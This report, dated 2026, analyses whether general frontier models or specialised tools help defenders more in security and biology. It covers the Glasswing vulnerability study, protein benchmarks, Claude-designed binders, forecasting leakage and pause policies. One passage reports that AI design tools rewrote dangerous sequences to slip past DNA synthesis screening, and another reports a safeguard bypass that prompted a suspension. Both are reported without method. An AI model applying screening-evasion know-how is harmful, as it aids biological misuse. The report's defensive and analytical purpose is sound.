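The group with access has 13 organisations, including Microsoft, Google, Apple, Cisco and Anthropic. Twelve had access at the launch in April, and IBM joined in May. Mosk mainly compares them with 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms barred throughout. He also compares them with 26 large firms from outside China, such as Oracle, Intel and Adobe, but only until the end of May, because Anthropic then gave access to about 150 more organisations without naming them. Nine Russian firms, also barred, make almost no difference because they publish so few CVEs.

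Mosk's method compares changes instead of levels. Let N be the number of vulnerabilities in a firm's products that become public in a month. He takes log(1 + N) for each firm, and the estimated effect β is roughly:

β = (average change at Glasswing firms) − (average change at comparison firms)

The comparison uses logarithms to measure percentage growth, which makes sense when one group discloses far more than the other. An estimate of β corresponds to a proportional rise of about e^β − 1.

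| Comparison | β | Rise in disclosures |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese firms, to September 2026 | 0.784 | 119% |
| The same, allowing for a trend of the Glasswing firms' own | 0.687 | 99% |
| The same, allowing for earlier access to Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.486 | 63% |
| Large firms outside China, to May 2026 | 0.339 | 40% |
| Chinese firms, with a pretend launch a year earlier | −0.034 | none |

At the firms' usual rate of 29 disclosures a month, the first estimate means about 36 extra per firm. High-impact flaws rose the most, by about 150%. Flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as a missing permission check, rose about as much as memory errors, so the model wasn't only finding bugs that crash programs. Vendors also fixed reported flaws as quickly as before, though this finding covers only flaws that were made public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that its partners had found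 over ten thousand serious flaws by late May, and that progress was now limited by how quickly the flaws could be checked, reported and patched.

### Whether attackers used the extra flaws

Publishing a flaw also tells attackers about it, so more disclosures could have meant more attacks. Mosk finds no sign of that. Before the launch, attackers had exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of publication. That share fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to Chinese firms. The fall in the share exploited within three months was smaller and could have been due to chance. Relative to the large firms outside China, the three-month share clearly fell, by about two thirds, but the fall in the one-month share was uncertain. In both comparisons, most of the decline was in zero-days, which are flaws that attackers were already exploiting when they became public.

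The number of exploited flaws stayed at about 6.5 a month across all the Glasswing firms, so the falling share doesn't mean that attackers did less. If 6.5 of 380 monthly disclosures are exploited, the share is 1.7%. If disclosures rise by two thirds, to 633, the same 6.5 make up only 1.0%. Mosk calls this dilution, and says he hasn't shown that defenders found flaws before attackers who would otherwise have used them. That would appear as a fall in the number of zero-days, probably after a delay, because attackers had already prepared most of the zero-days they used in those months before the launch took place.

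His numbers are also small. Attackers exploited eight of the Chinese firms' flaws within three months, against 59 of the Glasswing firms' flaws. These counts are enough to rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate change. Longer windows might give different results. According to The Decoder (2026), the security company VulnCheck put the median time from disclosure to the first confirmed exploitation at 80 days in the first half of 2026, so a one-month window misses more than half of cases.

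### How far the Glasswing study supports a causal claim

The biggest problem with Mosk's main estimate is that Anthropic had barred Chinese firms from all its models since September 2025, so they lacked Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, as well as Mythos Preview. When Mosk allows for this, the estimate drops from 119% to 63%. The correction may go too far, because the launch partners already had Mythos Preview in March and some of its early effect would be attributed to Opus. Still, a good part of the 119% could come from Opus 4.6, which anyone outside the barred countries could buy.

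The comparison with large firms outside China avoids this problem because those firms could also buy Opus, but it gives the weakest result. The 40% rise is significant only at the 10% level by Mosk's usual test, though a second test better suited to small groups gives a clearer result. The estimate differs from the main one partly because it covers a shorter period. The effect measured against Chinese firms was also smaller in the first two months than later.

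The Glasswing firms' own teams went from about 4 credited finds a month per firm to 32, which is the most direct sign that access to Mythos Preview helped, but those finds make up only about a third of the rise. Reports from outsiders, who had no access to the model, tripled from 18 to 54. Mosk found that outside researchers who had specialised in these firms' code before the launch reported fewer flaws there and moved to other companies' products, so most of the outside increase came from newcomers. Some of them were presumably using other AI tools. The newcomers' finds are counted as part of Mythos Preview's effect even though they couldn't use it, which makes sense only if the publicity around Glasswing drew them in.

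Anthropic also didn't choose the firms at random, and it offered the partners usage credits. A firm that joins a much-publicised security programme may well assign more staff to it. The estimate therefore reflects the combined effect of the model, the credits and any extra attention to security. The Chinese group is an awkward match because five firms, mostly makers of routers and phones, account for about two thirds of its vulnerabilities. Chinese law also restricts how firms disclose flaws, though Mosk looked for several signs of a clampdown after April and found none. With only 13 firms in one of the groups, the plausible range for the main estimate is about 40% to 240%.

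Despite these problems, the study is decent evidence that access to a frontier model helped large software firms find more flaws, because the eightfold rise in the firms' own finds would be hard to explain otherwise. The study can't show that a specialised system would have helped less, because no group of firms received one instead. Some Glasswing firms already had specialised tools, such as Google's Big Sleep and Cisco's security models, and the rise remains when Mosk leaves out either firm. That suggests the new model added something to what those tools could do, at least as the firms were using them.

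### What a fair field trial would record

A fair trial would draw projects at random from a list that neither side had written. All the systems would search the same version of the code over the same weeks, and a referee would open their sealed reports together, so that no system gained an advantage from going first or second. As in a fair test of models alone, the maintainers wouldn't know which system had written a report. They would record how severe each bug was, which reports were false alarms, and how long they spent checking.

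The referee would also need to record:

- the model, its settings and the scaffold used in each run
- the money, computing and staff hours that each team spent
- the dates on which a system found a flaw, the team reported it and users could install a fix
- any flaw that someone else later found in the same version, and any attack that used one

The overlap between two systems is worth recording too, since it gives a rough idea of how much both have missed. If one system finds n₁ real flaws, the other finds n₂, and m appear on both lists, the total number is roughly:

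N ≈ n₁n₂/m

If one system finds 60 flaws and the other finds 50, with 30 in common, the formula gives a total (N) of about 100, so the first system found around 60% of the flaws. The formula assumes that the two systems search independently. In practice, a flaw that is easy for one to find is often easy for the other, so the formula underestimates the total. Flaws that other people find later would show by how much.

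To separate the model's effect from the system's, the trial would have to test a purpose-built system on a cheap model, the same system on a frontier model, and that frontier model in a simple scaffold. The trial should also run more than once. One copy of the purpose-built system could keep its original model for a year while its engineers improved everything else, and another could switch to each new model as it came out. The gap between their results would measure how much of the progress came from new models.

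## Protein, genome and outbreak models against general models

Specialised models seem most likely to keep pace with general models in biology, because the best-known ones there learn from protein sequences, DNA and structures measured in laboratories instead of text. A model trained on every paper about a virus might still not learn how the virus's proteins fold.

The newest general models read protein sequences better than that suggests, though, and they can run the specialised models as tools. A team designing a treatment can use both, so it matters how much each contributes.

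### What AlphaFold, ESM and Evo 2 learn

Biologists write a protein as a string of letters, one for each amino acid, of which there are 20 common kinds. AlphaFold takes in this string along with the strings of related proteins from other species. Positions that tend to change together across these relatives are often close together in the folded protein. AlphaFold uses clues like this to predict where each atom is in space, and it estimates how reliable each part of the prediction is.

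AlphaFold-Multimer predicts the joint structure of several protein chains, so it can suggest whether an antibody would attach to a virus. *In silico discovery of nanobody binders to a G-protein coupled receptor* used it to screen nanobodies, small antibody fragments, and found some that bind tightly to a receptor involved in itching and inflammation.

The ESM models learn from sequences alone. In training, the developer hides some residues and has the model predict them from the others. *ViroGym* (2026), a set of tests on viral proteins, compares this to the way language models learn grammar from text. ESM-2 comes in sizes from 8 million to 15 billion parameters. Researchers can use such a model to judge a mutation by comparing the probabilities it gives to the new residue and the original one:

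score = log(p_new / p_original)

If the model gives the new residue a probability of 20% and the original 5%, the ratio is 4 and the score is about 1.4. A positive score means the change fits the patterns in natural proteins, but it doesn't directly show that the protein will do what a designer wants.

The Evo models work on DNA. According to Ananth (2025), in *Sequence Modelling in Computational Biology*, the first Evo has 7 billion parameters and learned to predict the next letter of DNA from 2.7 million genomes of microbes and the viruses that infect them. It can take in about 131,000 letters at once. Evo 2, released in 2025, also covers animals and plants and can take in about a million letters. Its developers left out the viruses that infect animals and plants as a safety precaution, so it is probably weakest on the viruses that matter most to defenders.

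Broader models don't always perform better within biology either. *Protriever* (2025) notes that protein language models trained on all protein families often do worse than models built for a single family at predicting how well a mutated protein works. The title of a 2026 preprint reports a similar result for proteins with many mutations: *Simple baselines rival protein language models in mutation-dense design of function tasks*.

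A general language model doesn't automatically learn this knowledge. Predicting the next word of a biology paper mostly requires knowing what people write about a protein, and rarely which of its residues touch, because papers seldom print whole sequences and almost never print coordinates. But developers of general models can add sequences to the training data. Scientists have catalogued billions of them, according to Biohub's *Introducing a world model of protein biology*, and most are public, unlike hospital records.

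Laboratory measurements are scarcer. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) calls data a critical bottleneck for biological AI, because scientists still collect most of it to answer their own questions rather than to improve models.

### General models on raw protein sequences

Few published tests compare current general models with leading biological models on the same proteins. The clearest is PG-LLM, a benchmark that Arora and colleagues posted in July 2026. *General-purpose language models are neurosymbolic reasoners able to annotate proteins from sequence* (Mungall and Joachimiak, 2026) summarises it. In 276 tasks, thirteen general models ranked mutated versions of a protein by how well each would work. The models received the original sequence and a description of the laboratory test, but no tools and no structure. The best general model beat most specialised predictors that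 use only the sequence, but not the leading specialised predictor.

In November, Tu and Chen reported that Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 could predict the next residue of little-studied proteins about as well as dedicated protein language models. On one set of questions, Fable 5.2 got 58.8% right, compared with 7% to 10% for simple rules such as repeating the last residue. Tu and Chen found little or no such ability in the other companies' models they tested. Their paper's title says that Anthropic trained Claude on protein sequences "at scale", but this is their inference. Mungall and Joachimiak draw no conclusion about the training.

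Mungall and Joachimiak then tested whether general models could do more useful work with only a sequence. The models had to name a protein's domains, which are parts that recur in many proteins, and notice when the researchers had replaced a residue an enzyme needs to work. For 12 recently released structures with no close relative among earlier ones, the models predicted the local shape at each residue (helix, strand or neither) and listed pairs of residues that are far apart in the chain but touch in the folded protein.

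| Task | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Neon | Opus 4.6 | Simple guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proteins with a correctly named domain (of 45) | 39 | 35 | 20 | 7 | not given |
| Replaced residues noticed (of 60) | 57 | 47 | 47 | 21 | not given |
| Local shape correct | 76% | 73% | 69% | 54% | 57% |
| Listed contacts correct | 37% | 19% | 28% | 8% | 2% |

The three newer models did far better than Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released nine months before the tests. To check whether the models simply treated any altered enzyme as broken, the researchers also made the same kind of change at 58 positions with no known function. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 called all 58 of those enzymes active. When the change was at a position the enzyme needs, Fable 5.2 called only 3 of 58 active and Opus 5.5 called only 8.

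This is impressive for models that mostly learn from text, but they are far from replacing AlphaFold, which outputs the whole structure. A correct structure would get every contact right. Mungall and Joachimiak didn't run AlphaFold or any other specialised predictor, so they make no claim about the size of the gap. The general models' mistakes were also hard to spot. For one bacterial enzyme, Fable 5.2 got 82% of the local shape right but none of its 19 contacts, and it confidently named the wrong kind of protein.

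If Tu and Chen are right about the training, general models improved partly because they were trained on the data used for specialised ones. In security, Anthropic instead credits better coding and reasoning. Gemini 4 Neon did well on the other tasks despite showing no skill at predicting the next residue, so sequence training may not explain all of the improvement. Mungall and Joachimiak ran Neon on the next-residue test only at a low reasoning setting, so that result is weak evidence.

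Designing proteins seems harder for language models than recognising them. *VibeProteinBench* (2026) tested general models, with and without tools, and language models with scientific training. Success rates fell sharply from recognising proteins to modifying them and generating new ones, and no model did well on all three tasks. Models with tools often chose the wrong settings for them.

### Life-science versions of frontier models

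OpenAI has also built a specialised biology model, GPT‑Rosalind, from a frontier model. *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) presented it in April as a reasoning model for biology, drug discovery and medical research. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a specialised AI model for drug discovery* describes it as fine-tuned for biochemistry, genomics and protein engineering. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Joy Jiao said the aim was better basic reasoning in such fields.

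At launch, the specialised model GPT-Rosalind had a small published lead over the general model GPT-5.4. It scored 75.1% on BixBench, a test of biological data analysis, while GPT-5.4 scored 73.2%. If GPT-5.4 was its base, the extra training removed about one error in 14. The training may have helped more on tasks that BixBench doesn't cover, such as protein design.

OpenAI later updated GPT-Rosalind with GPT-5.5's programming and tool-use skills, according to its *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* (2026). GPT-Rosalind, like GPT-6 Cyber, therefore improves partly because OpenAI's general models do.

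Access restrictions also affect which models a laboratory can use. GPT-Rosalind left its research preview in September 2026 but remains limited to organisations that OpenAI approves. Anthropic blocks protein design and other biology that could help make weapons in the public version of Claude Fable 5. A university laboratory without special access may therefore get more help from a weaker general model, or from the open specialised tools on their own.

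### The Virtual Lab

In 2025, Swanson and colleagues published an early example of general and specialised models working together on a countermeasure. Older antibodies had stopped working against new variants of SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19. Their Virtual Lab used a team of language-model agents, running on OpenAI's general model GPT-4o, to redesign nanobodies for these variants. The commentary *Virtual lab of artificial intelligence agents accelerating nanobody design against SARS-CoV-2 variants* describes how the work was divided.

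One agent acted as the principal investigator, setting the agenda and combining the others' ideas. Others had instructions to act as an immunologist, a machine-learning expert or a biologist, and a critic looked for errors. Together they built a procedure that starts from four known nanobodies and changes a few residues in each:

1. ESM scores possible mutations by how well they fit the patterns in natural proteins.
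2. AlphaFold-Multimer predicts how the mutated nanobody would sit against the virus's spike protein.
3. Rosetta, an older program based on physics, refines the predicted structure.
4. A weighted score combines the results and ranks the candidates.

The procedure designed 92 nanobodies for the laboratory to make and test. Most could be made in good amounts. Two gained binding to a new variant. A modified version of the nanobody Nb21 bound the variants JN.1 and KP.3, and a modified Ty1 bound JN.1.

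Two of the 92 nanobodies, about 2%, gained binding to a new variant, though others could still bind the older virus. Two good starting points can be enough for an antibody designer, but these were still far from being treatments, because a nanobody can bind to a virus without stopping it from infecting cells.

It is hard to say how much GPT-4o contributed. The agents chose the tools and wrote the procedure, while ESM, AlphaFold-Multimer and Rosetta supplied nearly all the information about particular mutations. A good computational biologist could have connected the same three programs, though probably more slowly. A laboratory can also reuse the procedure on the next variant without a better general model, or perhaps without any general model at all.

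### Claude with open protein tools

Anthropic ran a much larger test in 2026, in which Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview designed small proteins from scratch to bind 16 target proteins (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026, *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude*). For each target, the model read the literature, chose where on its surface the designs should bind, installed and ran open-source design programs, scored the candidates with structure predictors, and delivered a ranked list of 30. Two outside laboratories made every design and measured binding without knowing which model it came from. One target clumped together and gave no usable results, which left 15.

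| Campaign | Designs tested | Designs that bound | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, many targets at once | 390 | 88 | 22.6% |
| Mythos Preview, many targets at once | 390 | 104 | 26.7% |
| Mythos Preview, one target at a time | 450 | 158 | 35.1% |
| Opus 4.8, one target at a time (two targets) | 90 | 4 | 4.4% |

At least one of Claude's designs bound in 14 of the 15 cases, and its overall hit rate was 27%. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) puts the typical hit rate for protein design today at 10% to 15%. The comparison depends heavily on the choice of targets, because three easy ones supplied 175 of the 354 successful designs. Without them, Claude's hit rate falls to 17%.

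Comparisons on the same target are more useful. Adaptyv Bio, one of the two laboratories, had already run public design competitions on six of the targets, and it writes that Claude beat the hit rates in all six. Shanehsazzadeh, more cautiously, finds a clear advantage on four. On another, the enzyme 15-PGDH, Claude's higher rate comes from one success in 30 designs, against one in 106 for the competitors. Claude could also read the published results of four of the competitions, which the original competitors could not.

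The target most relevant to outbreaks was a surface protein of Nipah, a virus that often kills the people it infects. Claude's hit rate was 21%, compared with 10% for competitors, but the best competing designs bound more tightly. Those designs attach to the protein's stalk, while Claude's targeted the head. More attempts at the head might never have produced a binder that bound as tightly.

Claude relied on specialised models to generate and score structures, and it also got a lot of help from people. Its instructions ran to about 16,000 words, and about a third of them set out what an expert knows about designing such proteins. The rest covered budgets, delegation and checking. Anthropic also allowed up to $50,000 of computing for each multi-target campaign.

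The specialised models did at least as well as Claude at predicting which designs would succeed. Average precision measures how well a ranking puts successful designs near the top. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores roughly the share of designs that succeed. Claude's rankings scored 0.48, compared with 0.52 for rankings based on the structure predictors' own score, recalculated afterwards. Claude had based its rankings largely on those predictors, and its own judgement doesn't seem to have improved on them. Claude may have contributed more earlier, when it chose where to aim and which candidates to develop.

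The scoring tools have also been improving. On an earlier collection of 3,532 designs, AlphaFold 3 had an average precision of 0.55, while a combination of three newer open predictors, two of them from the ESM family, reached 0.66. Claude helped to run the comparison, but no general model did the scoring. This is fairly direct evidence that specialised tools can get better without a better general model to operate them.

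### Whether a newer general model got more from the same tools

Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview had the same instructions and tools when they designed against many targets at once. Mythos Preview's hit rate was 4.1 points higher. If every design were an independent trial, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large almost one time in five.

Many of the designs were variants of the same structure and so weren't independent, which weakens the evidence further. Opus 4.8 also did better on one of the hardest targets, the immune signal TNFα, producing all 12 successful designs while Mythos Preview's 60 attempts all failed. Eight of the 12 were variants of a single structure, so one lucky find could account for most of them. Shanehsazzadeh ran each combination of model and target only once and doesn't attribute the differences to the models.

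Mythos Preview improved more clearly when it worked on one target at a time. Its hit rate rose from 26.7% to 36.7% on the 13 targets it tackled both ways, but it also had 2.8 times as much computing per target, which could explain the whole increase.

Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports a hit rate of nearly 50% for the newer Mythos 5.1 across 12 targets. Mythos Preview had a hit rate of 35% across 15 targets, and leaving out its three worst targets would raise that to about 44%. The newer model may well be better, but the two headline figures don't show by how much.

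### A general model that writes the forecaster

A general model can also write a new specialised one. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün et al., 2025) describes ERA, a Google system that does this for problems where a program can score each attempt. A language model writes code, ERA runs it and records the score, and the language model writes variations. A search procedure selects which versions to develop further. ERA can try far more ideas than a person could code by hand.

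One of its tasks was forecasting COVID-19 hospital admissions in 52 US states and territories, up to three weeks ahead. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) coordinates a hub that combines weekly forecasts from dozens of expert teams into an ensemble, which is usually hard to beat.

The hub scores ranges and not just single numbers. A forecaster might say that admissions will fall between l and u with a probability of 80%. If α is the probability of landing outside the range (here 0.2) and d is how far outside it the true number falls, the score for that range is:

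S = (u − l) + (2/α) × d

The weighted interval score, or WIS, penalises a forecaster for giving a wide range and for missing the answer, so lower is better. It averages these penalties over several ranges and adds the error of the middle forecast. For the 2024/25 season, Google's program had an average WIS of 26 and the CDC ensemble had 29, an improvement of 11% for Google.

*Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts* (Bracher and Funk, 2026) found that virtually all of this improvement came from an unfair advantage. Hospitals often report late, so health agencies later revise the numbers. The expert teams had to forecast from the first version, while Google's program made its forecasts after the season, using the corrected version.

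Suppose a state reports 100 admissions, later corrects this to 130, and has 130 again the next week. A forecaster who gives an 80% range of 20 either side of the latest figure would predict 80 to 120 from the first report. That range is 40 wide and misses the true number by 10, so it scores 40 + 10 × 10 = 140 (lower is better). The same method would give 110 to 150 from the corrected figure and score only 40.

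Bracher and Funk sorted the forecasts by how much the latest figure had been revised. Google's program and the ensemble had the same error when the revision was 1% or less, but Google's error was 31% lower when the revision was more than 25%. Nine of the 1,430 combinations of state and week accounted for a fifth of the total improvement.

Google then entered a revised system in the hubs during the 2025/26 season, before anyone had the corrected numbers. Bracher and Funk report that it came first for all three diseases it forecast, which is much better evidence than the original result. The revised system combined several programs instead of choosing one. It may not stay first, because forecasters' rankings can change a lot between seasons.

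ERA also relied on earlier human work. In a three-week evaluation, 14 of its strategies beat the ensemble, and ten of those recombined existing methods. The finished forecasters are ordinary programs, so a health agency could keep running one without access to the language model that wrote it. People would still have to update it when a disease or the reporting changed. The forecasts don't show whether a newer language model would have written a better program, or whether the same model could have improved it with a longer search.

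### Screening DNA orders

Software for screening DNA orders works without a general model. Companies that make DNA are a good place to catch dangerous designs, because a design can't hurt anyone until somebody physically makes it. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* calls this step a key choke point.

Screening software can miss a dangerous sequence that someone has rewritten. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) tested this weakness with AI design tools. According to Microsoft, where the project began, thousands of altered sequences went undetected.

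The team worked with the software's makers to fix it by updating the threat databases and adjusting how the programs identify a match. In a second trial, the screening tools caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences, Donlon reports for GlobalSpec. The remaining 3% is still worrying, but the sequences were computer predictions, and nobody knows how many would make a working protein.

The screening software is a purpose-built system that people improved with ordinary engineering and expert cooperation. The design tools that exposed the gap in it were also specialised. If such tools kept improving, screening companies would have to keep repairing their software even if general models did not improve. A stronger general model might help them find the next gap sooner, but the study doesn't test that.

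### Separating the general model from its tools

The way to measure each contribution is to run the same specialised tools with older and newer general models. Suppose h(G, T) is the hit rate with general model G and toolset T. A protein-design test would need all four combinations of an old and a new G with an old and a new T:

gain from the general model = h(new, old) − h(old, old)

gain from the tools = h(old, new) − h(old, old)

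If upgrading both the general model and the tools raises h by more than the sum of the gains from upgrading each alone, better general models also make better use of better tools. A fifth group should run the tools from a fixed script, with no general model making decisions, because the other four groups can't show whether the older general model contributed anything.

Every group would need the same instructions, computing budget and time limit. The targets should have no published binders, so that newer models couldn't have been trained on the answers. Some targets should be viral proteins, and the laboratory should test both whether a design binds and whether it blocks the virus. As in Anthropic's campaigns, the laboratory shouldn't know which model produced a design.

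The test would have to be larger than Anthropic's. By the rule of thumb used for patient trials, reliably detecting the 4.1-point gap between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview would take about 1,760 independent designs per model. Designs from one campaign tend to succeed or fail together, though. Let m be the number of designs in a campaign and ρ the correlation between their results. The number needed grows by a factor of:

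1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 30 designs per campaign and a correlation of 0.1, this factor is 3.9, and each model would need nearly 6,900 designs. Detecting a bigger difference, such as hit rates of 20% and 30%, would take only about 1,170 designs per model, or three campaigns against each of 13 targets. Anthropic allowed $10,000 of computing for a campaign against one target, so these 39 campaigns would cost $390,000 per model before any laboratory work.

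Starting with outbreak forecasting would be cheaper. Before the season begins, each general model could write a forecasting program using the same data, search procedure and budget. All the programs could then submit weekly forecasts to the public hubs, to be ranked by how closely they match the later hospital counts.

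## What a pause on general models would cost defenders

The argument that a pause would cost defenders a lot has three premises:

1. Defenders need AI that keeps improving.
2. Specialised models and systems can't improve much without new general models.
3. A pause would hold defenders back more than attackers.

In security, the argument depends on all three premises, because defenders who had only today's AI might still be safe enough if attackers had nothing better. In medicine, it depends on only the first two, because a natural disease doesn't use AI and won't slow down when AI development does. A pause could therefore delay a vaccine without making security worse.

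### Who makes each case

Companies that sell frontier models come close to making this argument. In June 2026 the US government cut off access to two of Anthropic's models after learning of a way around the safeguards on one of them. Anthropic objects in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt all new deployments of frontier models, and adds that defenders use the disputed skill every day.

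But Anthropic also wants governments to be able to block unsafe models. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's, Sam Altman, joined calls in September for slower development. So neither company concludes that development should continue at full speed to help defenders.

The argument is strongest for abilities that arrive unexpectedly. Anthropic says it didn't explicitly train Mythos Preview for security, yet the model was much better than Opus 4.6 at building exploits. If work on general models had stopped with Opus 4.6, a security company would have had little reason to expect such a jump and no obvious way to produce it with security training. Mosk found that firms with access to Mythos Preview disclosed more flaws, which suggests that the jump helped defenders too. A long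 pause might prevent several jumps like this, and nobody can say in advance which fields they would help.

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre 2023, revised 2025) makes the best-known case for building tools instead. Anthony Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI. He wants governments to close the "gates" to AI that is at once smarter than humans, autonomous and general, and developers to work on powerful, trustworthy tools.

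His idea of a tool includes more than narrow models. The essay's website, Keep The Future Human, lists three examples of the least problematic systems: a bidding program that acts on its own, a small general language model, and AlphaGo, which is extremely capable at one game. Systems that combine two of the three features (autonomy, generality and high capability) are more useful but riskier, and he thinks managing them would take major effort. A scanner that searches code unattended is autonomous and may be very capable, but it isn't general, so it would presumably be permitted with supervision. GPT-6 Cyber is harder to place because OpenAI made it from a very capable general model and it can do long tasks on its own.

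Aguirre's strongest argument is that people can choose which abilities to develop. Software that finds memory errors doesn't need to be able to run a company or persuade voters, and AlphaFold predicts protein structures without being able to do either. He doesn't assume that tools are automatically safe. According to the notes for the Future of Life Institute's *Why we should build AI tools not AI replacements*, he also argues for liability, limits on access and external guardrails. Under those limits, some defenders would have to wait for permission to use even specialised models.

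Stanislav Fort of AISLE supplies much of the evidence that this approach could work in security, though he is arguing for systems like the one his company sells, not for a pause. He writes that the ability to find and fix unknown flaws was never "locked inside Mythos", but he excludes elaborate exploits from that claim. His system has also improved while new general models kept arriving, so his record can't show how well the system would do without them.

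### Three kinds of pause

A government could stop companies from training larger general models, stop them from releasing new ones, or withdraw models that people already use. The October proposal would pause the training of larger general models for about ten years. The three policies would affect specialised tools quite differently.

| Kind of specialist | Stop training larger general models | Stop releasing new general models | Withdraw existing general models |
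|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with domain training, such as CyberPal | Developers can keep training today's open-weight models, but no better base arrives | The same, unless a developer may use an unreleased model to teach a smaller one | Downloaded copies keep working, though using them may become illegal |
| Scientific model, such as AlphaFold | Progress continues if the rules leave researchers enough training hardware | Little direct effect | The model keeps working, but scientists lose the general model that operates it |
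| Purpose-built system, such as AISLE's | Engineers can keep improving everything around today's models | The same for outsiders, while AI companies can improve their own systems with newer models | The system falls back on a weaker model or stops, unless it runs on a local copy |
| Frontier-derived specialist, such as GPT-6 Cyber | The developer can train the existing base further, but gets no new base | The developer can build on an unreleased base, but may be unable to share the result | The specialist disappears with its base if the rule covers both |

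Under the second policy, AI companies would be the best-equipped defenders, and they could do some of the work for everyone else. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT-6 Astra found two unknown flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, during testing before its release, and OpenAI began reporting them to the engine's maintainers. Anthropic had also used Mythos Preview to search widely used software for flaws before announcing the model.

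If a pause covered only release, an AI company could still use its unreleased model to look for flaws in open-source software, because that code is public. A hospital or bank with private code would have to give the company access to it or go without the model's help. Anyone who stole the model would also have capabilities that most defenders lacked. For those defenders, a pause on release alone could be worse than a pause on training.

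The first policy would have to define "larger". OpenAI used reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining, to develop future versions of Astra. If a pause banned only bigger pretraining runs, companies could keep improving general models this way. Defenders would lose less, but the pause would also achieve less of what its supporters want. If the ban covered all training that makes a general model more capable, it would be hard to exempt security training on a model like Astra, because training a model to find flaws also gives it practice at programming.

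### How long the gains could last

Developers usually need more than a few months to learn how to get the best results from a model, so specialised tools would keep improving for a while after a pause began. Researchers more than doubled the number of flaws Claude Code found in web applications by writing it a procedure for each type of flaw, and they could have done that even years into a pause.

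Gains like this may get harder to find, though. Suppose there is a limit to what anyone can do with a given model, and that developers close half of the remaining distance to it every H years. After t years, they have made this share of the possible improvement:

1 − 2^(−t/H)

Suppose defenders using a fixed general model take H years to make half of the improvement still possible with it. If H is one year, they make 94% of the improvement within four years, and the last six years of a ten-year pause add only about 6%. If H is five years, a quarter of the improvement still remains after ten years. How much a pause would harm defenders therefore depends heavily on H. No test so far has measured H, because developers have always switched to a newer model long before they had made all the improvements possible with the old one.

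Slower improvement would matter less if defenders are held back more by fixing flaws than by finding them. After almost five months, maintainers had fixed 202 of the findings in Anthropic's public ledger. At about 40 fixes a month, the remaining 2,500 or so would take more than five years. The backlog will probably clear faster than that, because fixes take time to reach the ledger and some findings will turn out to be false. Still, many maintainers would have work for a long time even if no model ever found another flaw.

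This weakens the first premise but doesn't refute it. A better model might also write the patches, check them and sort the reports, which would shorten the queue. Current models have a lot of room to improve at this work. Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, tested how well models repair flaws in software that was never public. After a repair had stopped the first attack, another attack succeeded in 92 of 524 test intervals, or about 18%. The intervals weren't independent, so the true rate could be different, but a defender who tested repairs only against the original attack would have missed many bad ones.

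### The June suspension

In June 2026 the US government briefly tried something like the third policy on Anthropic's two newest models. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, with strong safeguards. It had also given a small number of trusted partners in Project Glasswing access to Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards.

The order arrived at 5:21pm Eastern time on 12 June, three days after the release. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that it was an "is-informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department tells a company that it needs an export licence. Anthropic needed one before giving access to any foreign national, including its own employees in the United States. Because it could not reliably check nationality in real time, it switched both models off for everyone.

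Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) and news reports together show who lost what:

| Users | Effect | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Lost Fable 5, kept Anthropic's other models | 12 June to 1 July |
| US organisations that the government approved | Lost Mythos 5 | 12 June to about 26 June |
| Other Glasswing partners with Mythos 5 | Lost Mythos 5 | 12 June to at least 30 June |
| Cisco and the security company Dragos | Kept the older Mythos Preview | no break reported |
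| Parts of the US National Security Agency (NSA) | Lost Mythos 5, possibly kept older versions | from about 19 June, end unclear |
| ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | Lost a planned place in Glasswing | end unclear |

The rows about Mythos Preview and the NSA are the least certain. Anthropic wrote on 12 June that its other models would not be affected, and Cisco and Dragos confirmed that they still had Mythos Preview, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*. But Anthropic didn't explain how it decided who kept access. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) relies on two anonymous sources and on an official quoted second-hand. That official said the NSA's red teams, which test its own networks by attacking them, had lost Mythos because they had it through the Glasswing programme.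 Cisco and Dragos also had access through Glasswing, so membership alone can't explain why the red teams lost it.

The suspension probably did defenders little harm, for reasons that wouldn't apply to a long pause. Defenders had had access to the two models for only three days, so few could have come to depend on them. Older models stayed available, including Opus 4.8 and, for some, Mythos Preview. The public was without Fable 5 for 19 days, about half a percent of ten years.

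Mosk's figures allow a rough estimate of the most a firm could have lost. After the Glasswing firms got Mythos Preview, their own teams' credited finds rose by about 28 a month per firm. A firm that lost that whole increase for two weeks would have missed about 13 finds, most of which it could have made later. The actual loss was presumably smaller, since some firms kept Mythos Preview. Public records would be a poor measure of it, because a CVE can appear long after the flaw is discovered.

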